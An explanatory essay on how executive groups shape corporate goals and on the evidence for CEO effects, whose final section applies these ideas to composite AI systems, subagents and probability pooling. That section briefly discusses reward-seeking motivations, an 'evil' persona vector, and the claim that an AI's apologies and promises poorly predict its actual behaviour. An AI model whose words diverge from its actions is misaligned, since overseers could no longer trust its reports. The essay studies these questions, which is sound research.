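He gave four causes for the changes, one of which was strategy. If a company makes only refrigerators, an engineer can understand most of what matters in it. But if it also owns a publisher and a shipping line, nobody at headquarters can be an expert in everything, and return on capital, which finance executives know how to use, is one of the few measures that apply to all three businesses.

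The second cause was the spread of the multidivisional form among large companies. In this structure, each group of products has its own division, and headquarters monitors the divisions' results and decides which of them get more money. In *The spread of the multidivisional form among large firms, 1919–1979*, Fligstein (2000) found that companies tended to adopt it when they had diversified, when their presidents came from sales or finance, and when other firms in their industry changed their structures. The influence may therefore run both ways, since finance executives favoured a structure that relied on financial reports, and firms with that structure needed people who understood the reports.

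The third cause was antitrust law. In 1950 Congress passed the Celler-Kefauver Act, which made it harder to buy firms in the same or closely related lines of business. Companies that wanted to grow through acquisitions had to buy firms in less closely related lines. According to *Le triomphe du directeur financier* (Zorn, 2003), finance managers told boards and investors that companies should diversify and that finance managers were the best people to manage diversification. Portfolio theory, which recommends that investors spread their money across different assets, later gave them another argument.

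The last cause was imitation. Companies copied the kind of leader that others in similar circumstances had chosen. A board that saw its rivals prosper under finance executives might appoint one too, even if its firm made a single product and had no plans to buy another business.

### Who decides what the problem is

Fligstein's history seems at first to support the theory that power goes to whichever department handles a firm's most critical problem. Manufacturing executives led when firms struggled to make enough goods. Sales executives took over when factories could make more than customers would buy, and finance executives did when growth required buying companies in unfamiliar industries. The business historian Alfred Chandler gave a related explanation, in which large companies developed new forms because they worked better. In both accounts, executives gain power because they can solve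 a problem the firm already has.

Fligstein thought this left out the struggle over what the problem was. Suppose the appliance maker wants to grow in 1951, but the new Celler-Kefauver Act stops it from buying a rival. The production chief proposes a larger factory, the sales chief proposes selling washing machines as well as refrigerators, and the finance chief proposes buying a furniture company. The law allows all three plans, so someone still has to persuade the board that one of them is best, and that the firm therefore needs the skills of the executive who proposed it.

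The two explanations make many of the same predictions, and imitation is hard to use to tell them apart because firms in one industry often have the same problems and might choose similar leaders without copying one another. To distinguish imitation from a shared problem, a researcher would need to find companies that appointed finance executives because others did, even though a different kind of executive would have suited their own circumstances better.

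A better test comes from the period after 1979, when many companies reorganized their finances and sold off businesses. If these companies were responding to objective problems, those with different debts and reserves should have reacted differently. But Zorn reports that Fligstein and Linda Markowitz found that differences in financial structure did not explain firms' choice of strategy. They argued that companies responded in financial terms because finance executives had already taught managers to see a company that way.

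The later breakup of the conglomerates, companies that owned many unrelated businesses, is harder to interpret. In the 1980s investors valued many of them at less than their parts would sell for separately, and buyers broke them up. Zorn thinks this counts against Chandler, because a form that had developed for its efficiency should not have gone out of fashion so quickly. But the Reagan administration had also relaxed antitrust enforcement, so companies could buy their competitors again. If the law had pushed firms into unrelated industries in the 1950s, we would expect some of them to return to their main business once the pressure eased, whoever was in charge. The state matters in both explanations, but they differ over how much freedom executives had to decide what its rules meant for the firm.

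### The conglomerate's fall and the next chief executives

If finance executives owed their power to the conglomerate, they should have lost it when the conglomerate fell out of favour. Ocasio and Kim (1999), in *The circulation of corporate control*, examined the backgrounds of new chief executives at large American manufacturing firms from 1981 to 1992. They treated each appointment as both a contest for the job and an ideological struggle. Choosing a candidate from operations, for example, also meant accepting that the firm's main problem lay in its factories.

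Ocasio and Kim concluded that finance's hold on large companies was weakening as the conglomerate lost support. Poorly performing firms tended to choose new chief executives with a background in operations. This fits the idea that power circulates when the ruling group's methods stop working, and suggests that finance had not become permanently entrenched. It also fits the simpler theory, because a firm with inefficient factories has reason to want someone who knows how to run them.

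Zorn disagreed that the financial view of the company had nearly disappeared, arguing that a new version had replaced the old one. In the old version, the conglomerate model, managers spread risk by buying businesses in different industries. In the new one, investors could spread their own risk by buying shares in many companies, while each company concentrated on what it did best and tried to raise its share price. In *Managing Investors*, Zorn, Dobbin and colleagues (2004) argue that finance managers installed this "core-competence" model themselves when hostile takeovers threatened undervalued conglomerates.

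Ocasio and Kim may be right about chief executives, and Zorn may be right about finance. A company could appoint an engineer as chief executive to run its main business and make a finance executive second in command to deal with investors. A count of chief executives' backgrounds would suggest that finance executives had lost power, even though they might now have more say over the targets the engineer had to meet. The chief executive's background is therefore a poor guide to power in the rest of the dominant coalition.

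### The rise of the chief financial officer

Zorn looked for this shift in the titles of executives at 429 large American companies between 1963 and 2000. He included firms that appeared or disappeared during the period, so that the results would not reflect only the survivors. None had a chief financial officer in 1963, and only 8 percent did by the late 1970s, but over 80 percent did by 2000. Chief operating officers, who manage daily business, had become more common earlier, but their spread then stalled, and only one company in three had one by 2000.

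The first chief financial officers mostly worked for highly diversified companies. Olin, which appointed one in 1970, had businesses in publishing, chemicals, aluminium and mobile homes. Most other companies still had treasurers and controllers who kept the accounts, arranged loans and drew up budgets after others had chosen the strategy. Even a chief executive with a background in finance tended to want an operating officer as deputy, who could run the factories while the chief executive looked for companies to buy.

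Zorn thinks an accounting rule helped change this. Inflation was high in the 1970s, but company accounts still valued a machine at what it had cost years before. In 1979 the body that sets American accounting standards required large companies to report the effects of rising prices. Managers feared their profits would look much smaller. One study put the average fall in pre-tax profit at 19 percent, but the research overall was inconclusive. The requirement was also fairly mild, because companies could put the new figures in a supplement and leave their main accounts unchanged.

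In Zorn's account, the business press exaggerated the threat and presented the chief financial officer as the answer. Gary Wilson, chief financial officer of the hotel company Marriott, said in 1980 that someone had to translate the accountants' language for top management, and that the finance chief was the best person to do it. Marriott had published inflation-adjusted accounts a year before it had to. Wilson was therefore coping with a real uncertainty, as people must to gain power in Thompson's theory. He was also telling other executives how important it was, as Fligstein would expect.

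Later events give a rough test of whether executives keep their power after the problem that brought it has faded. Inflation fell sharply in the early 1980s, and in 1986 the standard-setters let companies choose whether to report the inflation figures. Chief financial officers still became more common than chief operating officers in the middle of the decade and kept spreading, which suggests they did not depend on this one problem. Entrenchment could explain part of this, since companies rarely abolish a senior post once somebody holds it. But finance executives had also found new work. Analysts were publishing forecasts of each company's quarterly profits, share prices fell when companies missed them, and it was the finance chief's job to talk to the analysts.

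A title is only weak evidence of power, because a company can give its treasurer a grander one without changing the job. Zorn argues that the new title brought more responsibility. He cites a 1976 article by Louis Gerstner and Helen Anderson on the long fight between finance managers and planners for control of strategic planning. The planners had been winning in the late 1960s, but by 1976 finance managers were beginning to shape strategy. However, the finance department's influence hardly changed between 1996 and 2013 in the German business units that Homburg and Vomberg studied. Finance may gain power at headquarters without gaining it in the divisions, or its rise may have been mostly American.

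More recent reports suggest that finance chiefs have kept their position. Fortune (2022) described them as steadily outpacing chief operating officers as the chief executive's second in command. A growing share of companies had combined the finance and operating jobs, and chief executives of S&P 500 companies were less likely than before to have been chief operating officers. When one person holds both jobs, it is hard to tell whether finance or operations ranks second.

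The European Business Review (2012) reports that the number of senior managers reporting directly to the chief executive has grown rapidly, as companies have narrowed their focus and invested more in information technology. It also finds that decisions have moved up to headquarters. A division head may therefore have lost influence to the finance chief and to several new functional chiefs.

### Whether goals changed with the leaders

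Companies behaved differently under different leaders, but a new strategy doesn't always mean a new goal. Fligstein's conceptions of control are partly beliefs about what makes money. A sales executive who adds washing machines and a finance executive who buys the furniture company might both want the appliance maker to grow as fast as possible.

Zorn reports that John Michel and Donald Hambrick studied Fortune 500 companies from 1971 to 1974 and found that those that had diversified into unrelated industries had more top executives without operating experience. This finding doesn't show which came first. Finance executives may have led their companies into unrelated industries, or companies that had already diversified may have had less use for people who knew how to run a factory. Zorn says that finance-trained chief executives became more popular from the 1940s and that managers had accepted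 diversification by 1960, but the two trends overlap too much to settle the question.

The rise of shareholder value is a stronger case for a change of goals. Fligstein (2005), in *The End of (Shareholder Value) Ideology?*, describes managers in the 1970s who avoided borrowing and kept large cash reserves to protect their firms from inflation and high interest rates. By 1980, share prices were so low that many companies were worth more in pieces than as a whole. Investors and analysts accused managers of neglecting shareholders, and a wave of mergers from 1979 to 1987 broke up many firms and closed unprofitable plants. Managers who would once have kept a weak division to preserve the company's size or its workers' jobs now had to justify keeping it by its effect on the share price.

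Some managers lost their jobs in these takeovers, but others kept them by adopting the new goal. Fligstein writes that managers who wanted to stay in control learned to talk like the financial community, sold unprofitable businesses and took on debt. Companies also began to pay executives partly in shares and options, so a higher share price made them richer. Firms whose managers adapted in this way changed goals without a succession, so we would miss the change if we looked only at successions.

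The new targets could also lead a company to change what it reported without changing much of what it did. Suppose the appliance maker earns $12 million a year on assets of $100 million, a return of 12 percent. It sells factories worth $40 million, gives the money to its shareholders and rents the factories back. Its earnings fall to $9 million and its assets to $60 million, so its return rises to 15 percent, though the same workers make the same machines in the same buildings. Fligstein describes companies that leased equipment or moved assets into partly owned subsidiaries for this purpose. Much of this was legal, but the energy company Enron, whose finance chief Andrew Fastow had won an award from *CFO Magazine* in 1999, used such methods to commit fraud.

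Researchers disagree about who brought in the new goal. In Fligstein's history of the conglomerates, groups of managers fought for control of the company. Zorn thinks these struggles mattered much less in what followed. He argues that chief executives changed their preferences in response to financial markets and then promoted their finance managers, and that the new goal did not depend on a new kind of chief executive. In Mintzberg's terms, the external coalition had become less passive.

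Dobbin and Zorn (2005), in *Corporate Malfeasance and the Myth of Shareholder Value*, attribute the adoption of the new strategy to groups of business professionals rather than to investors. These groups persuaded both executives and shareholders that the strategy was in their interest. Work in Progress' *On the relationship between financialization and shareholder value* (2016) puts more weight on ownership. It argues that a rapid concentration of shareholdings changed managers' relations with the company's owners, so managers did not simply change their minds.

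Both explanations can be partly right. Large shareholders, unlike small, scattered ones, have a reason to press for change, and they can threaten to vote against the directors. But their power doesn't determine what they will ask for. In the 1960s many investors cared mainly about profits and dividends, and some welcomed conglomerates. So analysts and other professionals could have shaped what the newly powerful owners wanted, much as finance managers had once shaped what boards thought their companies needed.

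In 2005 Fligstein predicted that shareholder value was coming to an end, because earlier conceptions of control had each lasted about 20 to 25 years, the stock market had crashed in 2000, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had made it riskier to manipulate accounts. In 2019 the heads of 181 American companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, committing them to customers, workers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. But companies in the S&P 500 spent more than $900 billion on buying back their own shares in 2024, a record at the time. Buybacks return money to shareholders and tend to support the share price, so the revealed goals of large American companies seem to have changed less than their stated ones.

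## Whether executives cause strategy or are chosen for it

Finance executives led many of the companies that bought unrelated businesses, but some may have got the job because their boards already wanted to make such acquisitions. Researchers call this endogeneity, which occurs when the outcome or a hidden third factor affects the supposed cause, in this case the choice of chief executive. If a board settles on a strategy and then picks someone to carry it out, the strategy reflects the directors' goals, and the chief executive's background is only evidence of what they decided.

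### A hundred firms where executives make no difference

Suppose 40 of 100 firms plan acquisitions and will make them whoever is in charge, while the other 60 will make none. Boards that plan acquisitions prefer a finance person as chief executive, so 80 percent of the 40 firms hire a finance chief for the job, compared with only 20 percent of the 60.

| | Led by a finance chief | Led by someone else |
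|---|---|---|
| Firms that planned acquisitions | 32 | 8 |
| Firms that did not | 12 | 48 |
| All firms | 44 | 56 |
| Share that make acquisitions | 73% | 14% |

In the example, finance-led firms make acquisitions about five times as often as the others, although no executive has any effect. The gap disappears within each row, because all 40 firms in the first row buy companies and none of the 60 in the second row do. Researchers usually can't group real firms this way, because boards rarely publish their plans. Researchers can control for a firm's size and past profits, but doing so narrows the gap only to the extent that size and profits are related to what the board intended.

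### Other ways to mistake a correlation for an effect

The example shows selection by boards, in which the board chooses an executive after a plan is made. In reverse causality, the company is already carrying out the strategy when the executive is chosen. Suppose the appliance maker buys six small rivals, its finance chief arranges the loans, and the directors come to depend on the finance chief so much that they offer that person the top job. A survey taken afterwards would find a finance executive in charge of an acquisitive company. Thompson's theory predicts this sequence. If he is right, some of the links that upper echelons researchers find between executives and strategies must exist because the strategy led to the executive's appointment.

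A hidden common cause can also link executives to strategy, even if nobody planned the match. When interest rates fall, acquisitions become cheaper and executives who know lenders become more attractive, so firms may make more acquisitions and hire more of these executives.

*The Breadth Premium* (2025) tests whether a firm's shares do better in the three years after it appoints a chief executive with a varied career. Its sample is the 650 largest public companies in 2023, which introduces survivorship bias. Suppose broadly experienced executives gamble, so that half their firms gain 60 percent in value and half lose 60 percent, while specialists' firms stay level. The average change is zero for both groups. But if the firms that lost 60 percent are too small to make the 2023 list, the broadly experienced executives will seem to have raised their firms' value by 60 percent.

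### Teams that choose people like themselves

Sitting executives also help to choose their colleagues, so the make-up of a top team depends partly on who held power before. *The Genesis of Top Management Team Diversity* (Boone, van Olffen and colleagues, 2004) cites a study by James Westphal and Edward Zajac of 413 large American companies. New directors tended to resemble the chief executive where the chief executive was more powerful than the board, and the existing directors where the board was more powerful.

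Boone and colleagues looked for the same tendency in the top teams of the five largest Dutch newspaper publishers from 1970 to 1994. They measured how much each executive differed from the rest of the team in age, education, publishing experience and whether they had been promoted from within. They counted a team as powerful if its members knew the firm and the industry better than the board did. They expected powerful teams to keep their membership similar, except when poor results, diversification or tough competition gave the firm a reason to want a more varied team.

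| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Executives unlike their colleagues are more likely to leave | Supported |
| Powerful teams hire people like themselves | Supported in one of two analyses |
| Power makes a team more likely to lose its unlike members | No reliable effect |
| Pressure leads teams to hire people unlike themselves | The opposite for worsening results and diversification; no reliable effect of competition |
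| Pressure weakens powerful teams' tendency to hire people like themselves | The opposite for competition; no reliable effect otherwise |
| Pressure makes unlike members less likely to leave | The opposite for diversification; no reliable effect otherwise |
| Pressure weakens any effect of power on unlike members' departures | No reliable effect |

Boone and colleagues estimate that an executive one standard deviation further from the rest of the team was about twice as likely to leave at any given time. Teams under pressure favored similar people. The researchers suggest that threatened people may prefer familiar colleagues, or that similar people may work better together when times are hard.

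These results complicate the research on whether mixed teams change strategy. If diversified publishers hire similar people and lose dissimilar ones, diversification affects who is on the team. Researchers who study firms at a single date could easily conclude instead that the team's uniformity caused the diversification.

The evidence that power leads teams to hire executives like themselves is thinner. It rests on 40 new executives, and Boone and colleagues could not see which other candidates were available. Their measures of a team's power and an executive's similarity to it also overlap, because both include careers inside the firm and experience of publishing.

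### Following managers from firm to firm

One remedy is to check whether the same person does similar things at different companies. Bertrand and Schoar estimated a fixed effect for each of roughly 500 American managers, which is the average amount by which a firm's policy departs from its usual level while that manager is there. Every manager had spent at least three years at each of two or more firms between 1969 and 1999. If a manager's first and second employers both buy unusually many companies during the manager's time there, the extra acquisitions count as the manager's effect.

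The table shows how much of the variation in each policy the model explained before and after adding the managers. The figures are adjusted for the number of variables.

| Policy or result | Without managers | With managers |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 91% | 96% |
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 36% |
| Debt | 39% | 41% |
| Dividends | 65% | 72% |
| Research spending | 78% | 83% |
| Overheads | 46% | 83% |
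| Return on assets | 72% | 77% |

Chief executives accounted for only 3 of the 11 points for acquisitions. Most of the rest came from chief operating officers and division heads.

This method controls for lasting differences between firms, but not for how firms choose their managers. Bertrand and Schoar wrote that there is "no such thing as a random allocation of top executives to firms", and that they did not hope to estimate a causal effect. A board that wants to expand may hire someone known for acquisitions. That reputation may even be accidental, if the manager's last firm happened to join a wave of mergers. In either case, both of the manager's employers buy companies, and this pattern appears in the model as the manager's personal style.

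The managers who move between firms may also be unusual. Jenter and Cziraki found that more than 80 percent of new chief executives were current or former employees or board members of the firm, and that firms hired another company's chief executive in only 3 percent of cases. Directors already knew over 90 percent of the people they appointed, so they could choose someone for a style they had already seen.

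Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, challenged the idea of personal style by looking at why chief executives leave. When a chief executive dies, the timing of the change has little to do with the board's plans, whereas a dismissal may be the first step in a new strategy. *Managers Who Lack Style* (Small, 2011), a post about an earlier version of the paper, describes a sample of 8,615 firms between 1990 and 2007 and reports no unusual changes in growth, investment, debt or profitability after deaths, health problems and, in some tests, ordinary retirements. In the 2013 version, Fee and colleagues also checked whether policies varied more widely than usual after such departures, since the effects of bold and cautious successors could cancel out on average, and found that they did not.

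Policies did change unusually sharply after departures that the board might have planned. Fee and colleagues also found no sign that managers carried a style from one employer to the next, and argued that the standard statistical test for manager effects was unsuitable. Their argument fits a later finding by Jarosiewicz and Ross that managers seem to have styles even when they are randomly assigned to firms in the data. Researchers have continued to use manager fixed effects. *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (Schoar, Yeung and Zuo, 2020), for example, uses them to attribute some of the differences in firms' exposure to market-wide risk to individual managers.

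Fee and colleagues infer from their results that executives do affect policy and that boards anticipate this when they choose. They found that the changes after planned departures were larger when boards probably had more candidates to choose from. A wider choice should make no difference if any competent person could carry out the board's plan. An executive can therefore be both chosen for a strategy and necessary to it. If the eight firms without a finance chief in the example had been unable to complete their acquisitions, finance chiefs would have had a real effect, but the goal would still have come from the boards.

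The lack of change after executives died also has two possible explanations. The executives may have had no style of their own, or their boards may have quickly found successors with the same style.

### Hospital stays and sudden deaths

Illness and death come closer to an experiment, because boards don't schedule them. The events differ in what they change.

| Event | What changes | What stays the same |
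|---|---|---|
| Chief executive goes into hospital | How much time and attention the firm gets from its chief executive | Who holds the job |
| Chief executive's close relative dies | The chief executive's attention | Who holds the job |
| Chief executive dies suddenly | Who holds the job | The board and any plans it has already made |

Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, studied hospital stays by chief executives in Denmark. According to INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen teaches, they had data on nearly 13,000 small and medium-sized firms. Profitability and investment fell when the chief executive was in hospital. The effects were larger for younger chief executives, in growing and family-controlled firms, and in industries that rely on skilled people.

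Bennedsen and colleagues did not find the same pattern for other senior executives, which is evidence against reverse causality. If the stress of a bad year were putting chief executives in hospital, we would expect it to affect other senior executives too. Similarly, an earlier paper also called *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2010) linked worse operating results to the deaths of chief executives and of their close relatives, but not to the deaths of board members.

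Hospital stays isolate the value of having the chief executive at work, but they provide little evidence about how chief executives differ. Firms could suffer when their chief executive was away even if every chief executive in Denmark were identical.

Researchers can use deaths in office to compare one executive with another. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, identified 449 chief executives of public American firms who died in office between 1980 and 2012. They focused on the 152 who died without any sign of earlier illness. They excluded ten suicides, which a firm's troubles might have caused, and found no sign that these firms' shares had performed badly before the deaths.

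On average, share prices fell by about 1 percent over the four days around the news, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the price fell by at least 13 percent in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11 percent in another tenth. Return on assets also barely changed on average over the next two years, but individual firms had unusually large rises and falls. Investors seemed to know which firms would suffer. Relative to similar firms, the three-year failure rate was 14 percentage points higher among the third of firms with the worst share-price reactions than among the third with the best.

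These results count against the strongest version of the objection, that boards always pick the right person for the right strategy. If they did, no firm would become more valuable when its chief executive died. Jenter and colleagues think poor matches between executives and firms explain more of the gains than the prospect of paying a successor less. In the 48 cases with usable data, the median change in yearly pay was about 0.01 percent of the firm's market value.

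Fee and colleagues may have missed this spread in performance because they had only 109 deaths and combined sudden deaths with those that followed an illness. Jenter and colleagues found no unusual spread in performance when they examined deaths after illness separately. Their evidence is weaker for policy than for performance. After sudden deaths, changes in dividends, cash holdings and sales growth varied unusually widely, but changes in investment, research spending and debt did not.

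A sudden death makes the timing of a succession random, but the board still chooses the successor. If a powerful founder had blocked a new strategy that the directors had wanted for years, the founder's death would let them adopt it. The death would change the firm's direction, but the new goals might be the directors' rather than the successor's.

### Fake successions in Hungary

Deaths are rare, so researchers also want to learn from ordinary successions, which are much more common. But many chief executives serve for only a few years, and a few years' results are a noisy measure of ability. Koren, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *CEOs and Firm Performance*, dealt with this noise in data on every firm in Hungary from 1992 to 2022.

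Suppose we call a new chief executive better than the old one if the firm was more productive under the new one. Productivity will then seem to rise whenever a better chief executive arrives, even if all chief executives are identical, because luck partly determines which ones we call better. Koren and colleagues measured this bias with placebo transitions. They picked random dates at firms with stable leadership and treated each date as the start of a new chief executive's tenure. Any apparent gain or loss around these dates must come from something other than a change of leader.

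If productivity rose by 8 percent after a change to a better chief executive and by 5 percent after a fake change (both figures are invented), the effect of the new leader would be the difference, 3 percentage points. After this correction, *CEOs and Firm Performance* estimates that a better chief executive raises a firm's performance by 3 percent and a worse one lowers it by 2 percent. The paper is still in its first version, from September 2025, so these numbers may change.

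Placebo transitions remove noise more convincingly than they remove selection. If owners tend to bring in a more capable chief executive just as a large order arrives, placebo transitions in stable firms won't reproduce that coincidence. The estimates also concern how well chief executives run a firm, not what they want it to do. Koren and colleagues assume that owners make the strategic decisions and chief executives the operational ones, which is plausible for the small firms that make up most of any economy.

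### Matching chief executives to firms

Selection can hide an effect of executives as well as create the appearance of one. Suppose 50 firms have routine production and 50 have complex production, and two kinds of chief executive differ in how well they suit each type of firm. The yearly profits below are invented.

| | Hands-on manager | Coordinating leader |
|---|---|---|
| Routine production | $10 million | $8 million |
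| Complex production | $6 million | $10 million |

If every board chooses the right kind of executive, all 100 firms earn $10 million. A researcher who compares leaders with managers will find no difference in earnings, even though the wrong choice would cost a firm up to $4 million. Now suppose leaders are scarce, so 17 of the complex firms have to hire managers. Firms under leaders still average $10 million, while firms under managers average about $9 million. Leaders now appear to be better for every firm, but a routine firm that hired one would earn $2 million less.

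In *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, Bandiera, Prat and colleagues (2020) found evidence of this kind of mismatch. Every day for a week, they phoned 1,114 chief executives or their assistants at manufacturing firms in six countries and recorded what the executives did. An algorithm then placed each executive between two patterns of behaviour. "Managers" spent more time with production staff and in one-to-one meetings, while "leaders" spent more time with other top executives and in large meetings involving several functions. A shift of one standard deviation towards leader behaviour was associated with 7 percent higher sales, holding the firm's labour and capital constant.

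A firm's performance before it appointed a chief executive was unrelated to how that person later behaved, and firms that hired leaders became more productive only gradually, over about three years. Both findings make it less likely that productive firms had merely attracted leaders or required their chief executives to behave like them. However, Bandiera and colleagues could not separate executives' behaviour from their other qualities. If leaders succeed because of their charisma, a manager who copied how they spend their time might do worse than before.

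They then estimated a model that allowed either for leaders to be better everywhere or for different firms to need different people. The data fitted the second. Most firms under managers were as productive as those under leaders, but 17 percent of firms had the wrong type of CEO, usually because there were too few leaders. The share was 36 percent in the poorer countries and 5 percent in the richer ones. Dahlstrand, László and colleagues (2025), in *CEO-Firm Matches and Productivity in 42 Countries*, found that mismatches could reduce the affected firms' productivity by up to 20 percent. They also found fewer leaders in poorer countries, which they relate to opportunities for training.

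How well markets match executives to firms is itself hard to measure. *A Random-Effects Model Reveals Strong Positive Sorting in CEO Labor Markets* (2026) uses Hungarian data to ask whether better chief executives run better firms. The usual method, with a fixed effect for each firm and each executive, gives a correlation of −.6, as if the best people ran the worst firms. The trouble is that when luck makes an executive look better than they are, the model must make the firm look worse by the same amount. Suppose the true effects each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of .7. If errors of this kind have a variance of v, the estimated correlation is

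(0.7 − v) / (1 + v),

which falls to −.6 when v is about 3.25. By estimating the overall distribution of firm and executive effects, instead of hundreds of thousands of separate ones, the 2026 study obtains a correlation of .7. If better executives do mostly run better firms, any simple comparison of executives will give them credit for advantages their firms already had.

### People and traits

Testing whether a trait such as age affects a firm is harder still. Jenter and colleagues found that share prices tended to fall after the sudden deaths of young chief executives and rise after those of old ones. The table shows their estimates with executives split at the median age of 62 and the median tenure of 14 years.

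| | Shorter tenure | Longer tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | −3.3% | −4.0% |
| Older | −0.5% | +3.7% |

Investors welcomed the deaths only of chief executives who were both old and long-serving, so age alone does not explain the gains. Jenter and colleagues suspect that many of these executives had become too entrenched to remove. Only the timing of the deaths was random, not which firms had old chief executives. Firms with weak boards may keep their chief executives longer, in which case the difference between reactions to old and young executives' deaths partly reflects differences in their boards. Together, all the executive and firm traits that Jenter and colleagues included explained less than 35 percent of the variation in share-price reactions.

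To test whether an executive's trait affects strategy, researchers need something that changes the trait without changing which firm the person ends up running. Schoar and Zuo used the state of the economy when future chief executives started work. Those who started in a recession later ran firms that invested less, spent less on research and borrowed less, though the firms' return on assets was similar. Few people can choose the economy they graduate into, so cautious people are unlikely to have chosen to start in a recession. But boards that already wanted caution could still have picked these executives for it. The comparison of Harvard graduates before and after a change in the strategy course has the same weakness if employers knew about the change.

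The evidence that individual chief executives affect their firms is therefore stronger than the evidence that any one of their traits does. A sudden death can show that it mattered who ran the appliance maker, but not whether that was because the person was 64, had trained as an engineer or cared about the workers. A board that hired another 64-year-old engineer would therefore have little reason to expect the same strategy.

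## Which parts of a composite AI system would dominate its goals

Researchers who study firms may have to wait for an executive to die suddenly before they can see what changes without that person. Engineers can remove one part of an AI system, run the same task again and compare the results. This should make theories of the dominant coalition easier to test on composite AI systems, in which an observer can describe each part as pursuing an objective, than on firms. But it isn't always clear what the parts are, or whether they have goals.

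### Agents, modules and tendencies

The answer depends on the kind of system.

| System | What we can observe | What we infer |
|---|---|---|
| A team of AI agents that exchange messages | The agents, their instructions and their messages | Whether an agent pursues the goal in its instructions |
| A pipeline of modules, such as a search tool, a writer and a safety filter | The modules and the scores their designers trained them on | Whether a module serves the same aim in new situations |
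| Competing tendencies inside one trained network | The network's behaviour and some internal patterns that affect it | That the tendencies are separate parts, and that they have goals |

The parts of a team of AI agents are as real as the departments of a firm, and we can read the goal assigned to each agent. Saying that a safety filter in a pipeline "wants" safety may add little if the filter only sorts text into two classes.

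Saying that a single network has parts with goals is mostly a way of describing its behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes motivations as voting for actions, so that a reward-seeking motivation, for example, votes for whatever it predicts will earn a high reward. The model is meant to help forecast what an AI will do and does not imply that the network contains anything structured like a motivation.

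There is some evidence that AI systems have internal parts. Researchers at Anthropic start from a trait, such as "evil", and a description of it, and find a pattern of activity in the network that controls the trait. They call this pattern a persona vector, and they demonstrated the method on two small open models. Persona vectors show that a tendency can be located within a network, but not that the tendency makes plans or has aims of its own.

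Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, argues that the part of an AI that talks to users does not seem to control the part that writes code or prose. He compares the first part to Germany's ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who wanted good relations and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. Yudkowsky bases this on his impressions from using two AI models from the summer of 2026, not on measurements. If he is right, an AI's apologies and promises are as poor a guide to its revealed goals as a mission statement is to a firm's.

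### Subagents with a veto

John Wentworth argued in 2019 that a system can behave sensibly without having a single set of goals. Suppose a system chooses between designs for a program and has two subagents, one that values speed and one that values security. Either can veto a change. (The scores are invented.)

| Design | Speed | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 2 |
| Improved | 3 | 3 |
| Fast | 5 | 1 |

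The system will switch from the plain design to the improved one, because both subagents' scores rise. Between the plain and fast designs, it keeps whichever it has, so its preferences are incomplete. Nobody can exploit it with a series of trades that leaves it worse off, because each subagent blocks any step that lowers its own score.

Wentworth also argued the converse, that if nobody can exploit a system with incomplete preferences, we can view it as a committee of this kind. This result is about how to represent behaviour, so a system could fit the description perfectly without containing a committee.

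*Why Not Subagents?*, a reply from 2023, argues that such a committee tends not to last, because its members can gain by making contracts. Suppose two upgrades are equally likely to come up. One adds 3 points to speed and takes 1 from security, while the other adds 3 to security and takes 1 from speed. If the speed and security subagents can each veto an upgrade, the system rejects both. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever comes up, each can expect to gain (3 − 1)/2 = 1 point. The system then acts as if it had one goal that combines speed and security.

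The contract does not fix a single weight on speed. The system would accept both upgrades with any weight between 1/4 and 3/4, so the subagents could still bargain over the weight, much as Cyert and March's coalition members bargain over policy. Contracts may also be difficult to arrange, or fail. Economists have known since the 1980s that when a buyer and a seller each have private information, no voluntary arrangement without a subsidy can guarantee that they make every worthwhile trade. Subagents that hide information from each other might have the same problem.

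### Pooling probabilities

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, replace vetoes with probabilities. They treat an agent as a list of probabilities for possible outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it favours. There are two standard ways to combine several agents, with weights β that add up to 1:

linear pool: P(o) = β_1 P_1(o) + … + β_n P_n(o)

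logarithmic pool: P(o) = P_1(o)^β_1 × … × P_n(o)^β_n ÷ Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose part A gives an action a probability of 0.9 and part B gives it 0.4. With equal weights, the linear pool is their average, 0.65. For the logarithmic pool, we take the geometric average for acting, √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.60, and for not acting, √(0.1 × 0.6) = 0.245. Dividing 0.60 by the sum of the two gives 0.71.

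The logarithmic result is closer to A because this method averages the log odds, and A's odds of 9 to 1 are further from even than B's odds of 2 to 3. The difference grows as A becomes more certain.

| A's probability | B's probability | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 0.999 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

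Two parts with equal power weights can therefore have very unequal influence. In the last row, A has something close to a veto.

Lee and colleagues focus on the logarithmic pool because many networks produce their output by adding up scores and converting the totals into probabilities. If several components add to the scores, the result is a logarithmic pool. A linear pool behaves as if one component were picked at random, with probability equal to its weight, and decided alone.

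They also ask when every part gains from joining. They score a part by the average logarithm of the probabilities it assigns to the outcomes that occur, so its score rises when outcomes it favours become more common. With two outcomes, two parts that disagree can't both gain. The pooled probability lies between theirs, so at least one part's favoured outcome becomes less likely than that part's own probability for it. In the example above, both lose. With three or more outcomes, both can gain.

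| | Shared aim | A's alternative | B's alternative | Score for each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part A alone | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.36 |
| Part B alone | 90% | 1% | 9% | −0.36 |
| Linear pool | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.45 |
| Logarithmic pool | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% | −0.32 |

Under the logarithmic pool, each part's alternative loses probability because the other part gives it so little, and the shared aim gains probability. Lee and colleagues prove that this can't happen under a linear pool, and that some sets of parts can't all gain, whatever their weights.

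Another of their theorems shows that any set of probabilities can come from many different combinations of parts, which makes it hard to say which part dominates a real network. The 0.71 in the example could equally come from parts with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.857, neither of which opposes the action. Researchers face the same problem when they try to infer executives' power weights from a firm's choices, but they at least know who the executives are.

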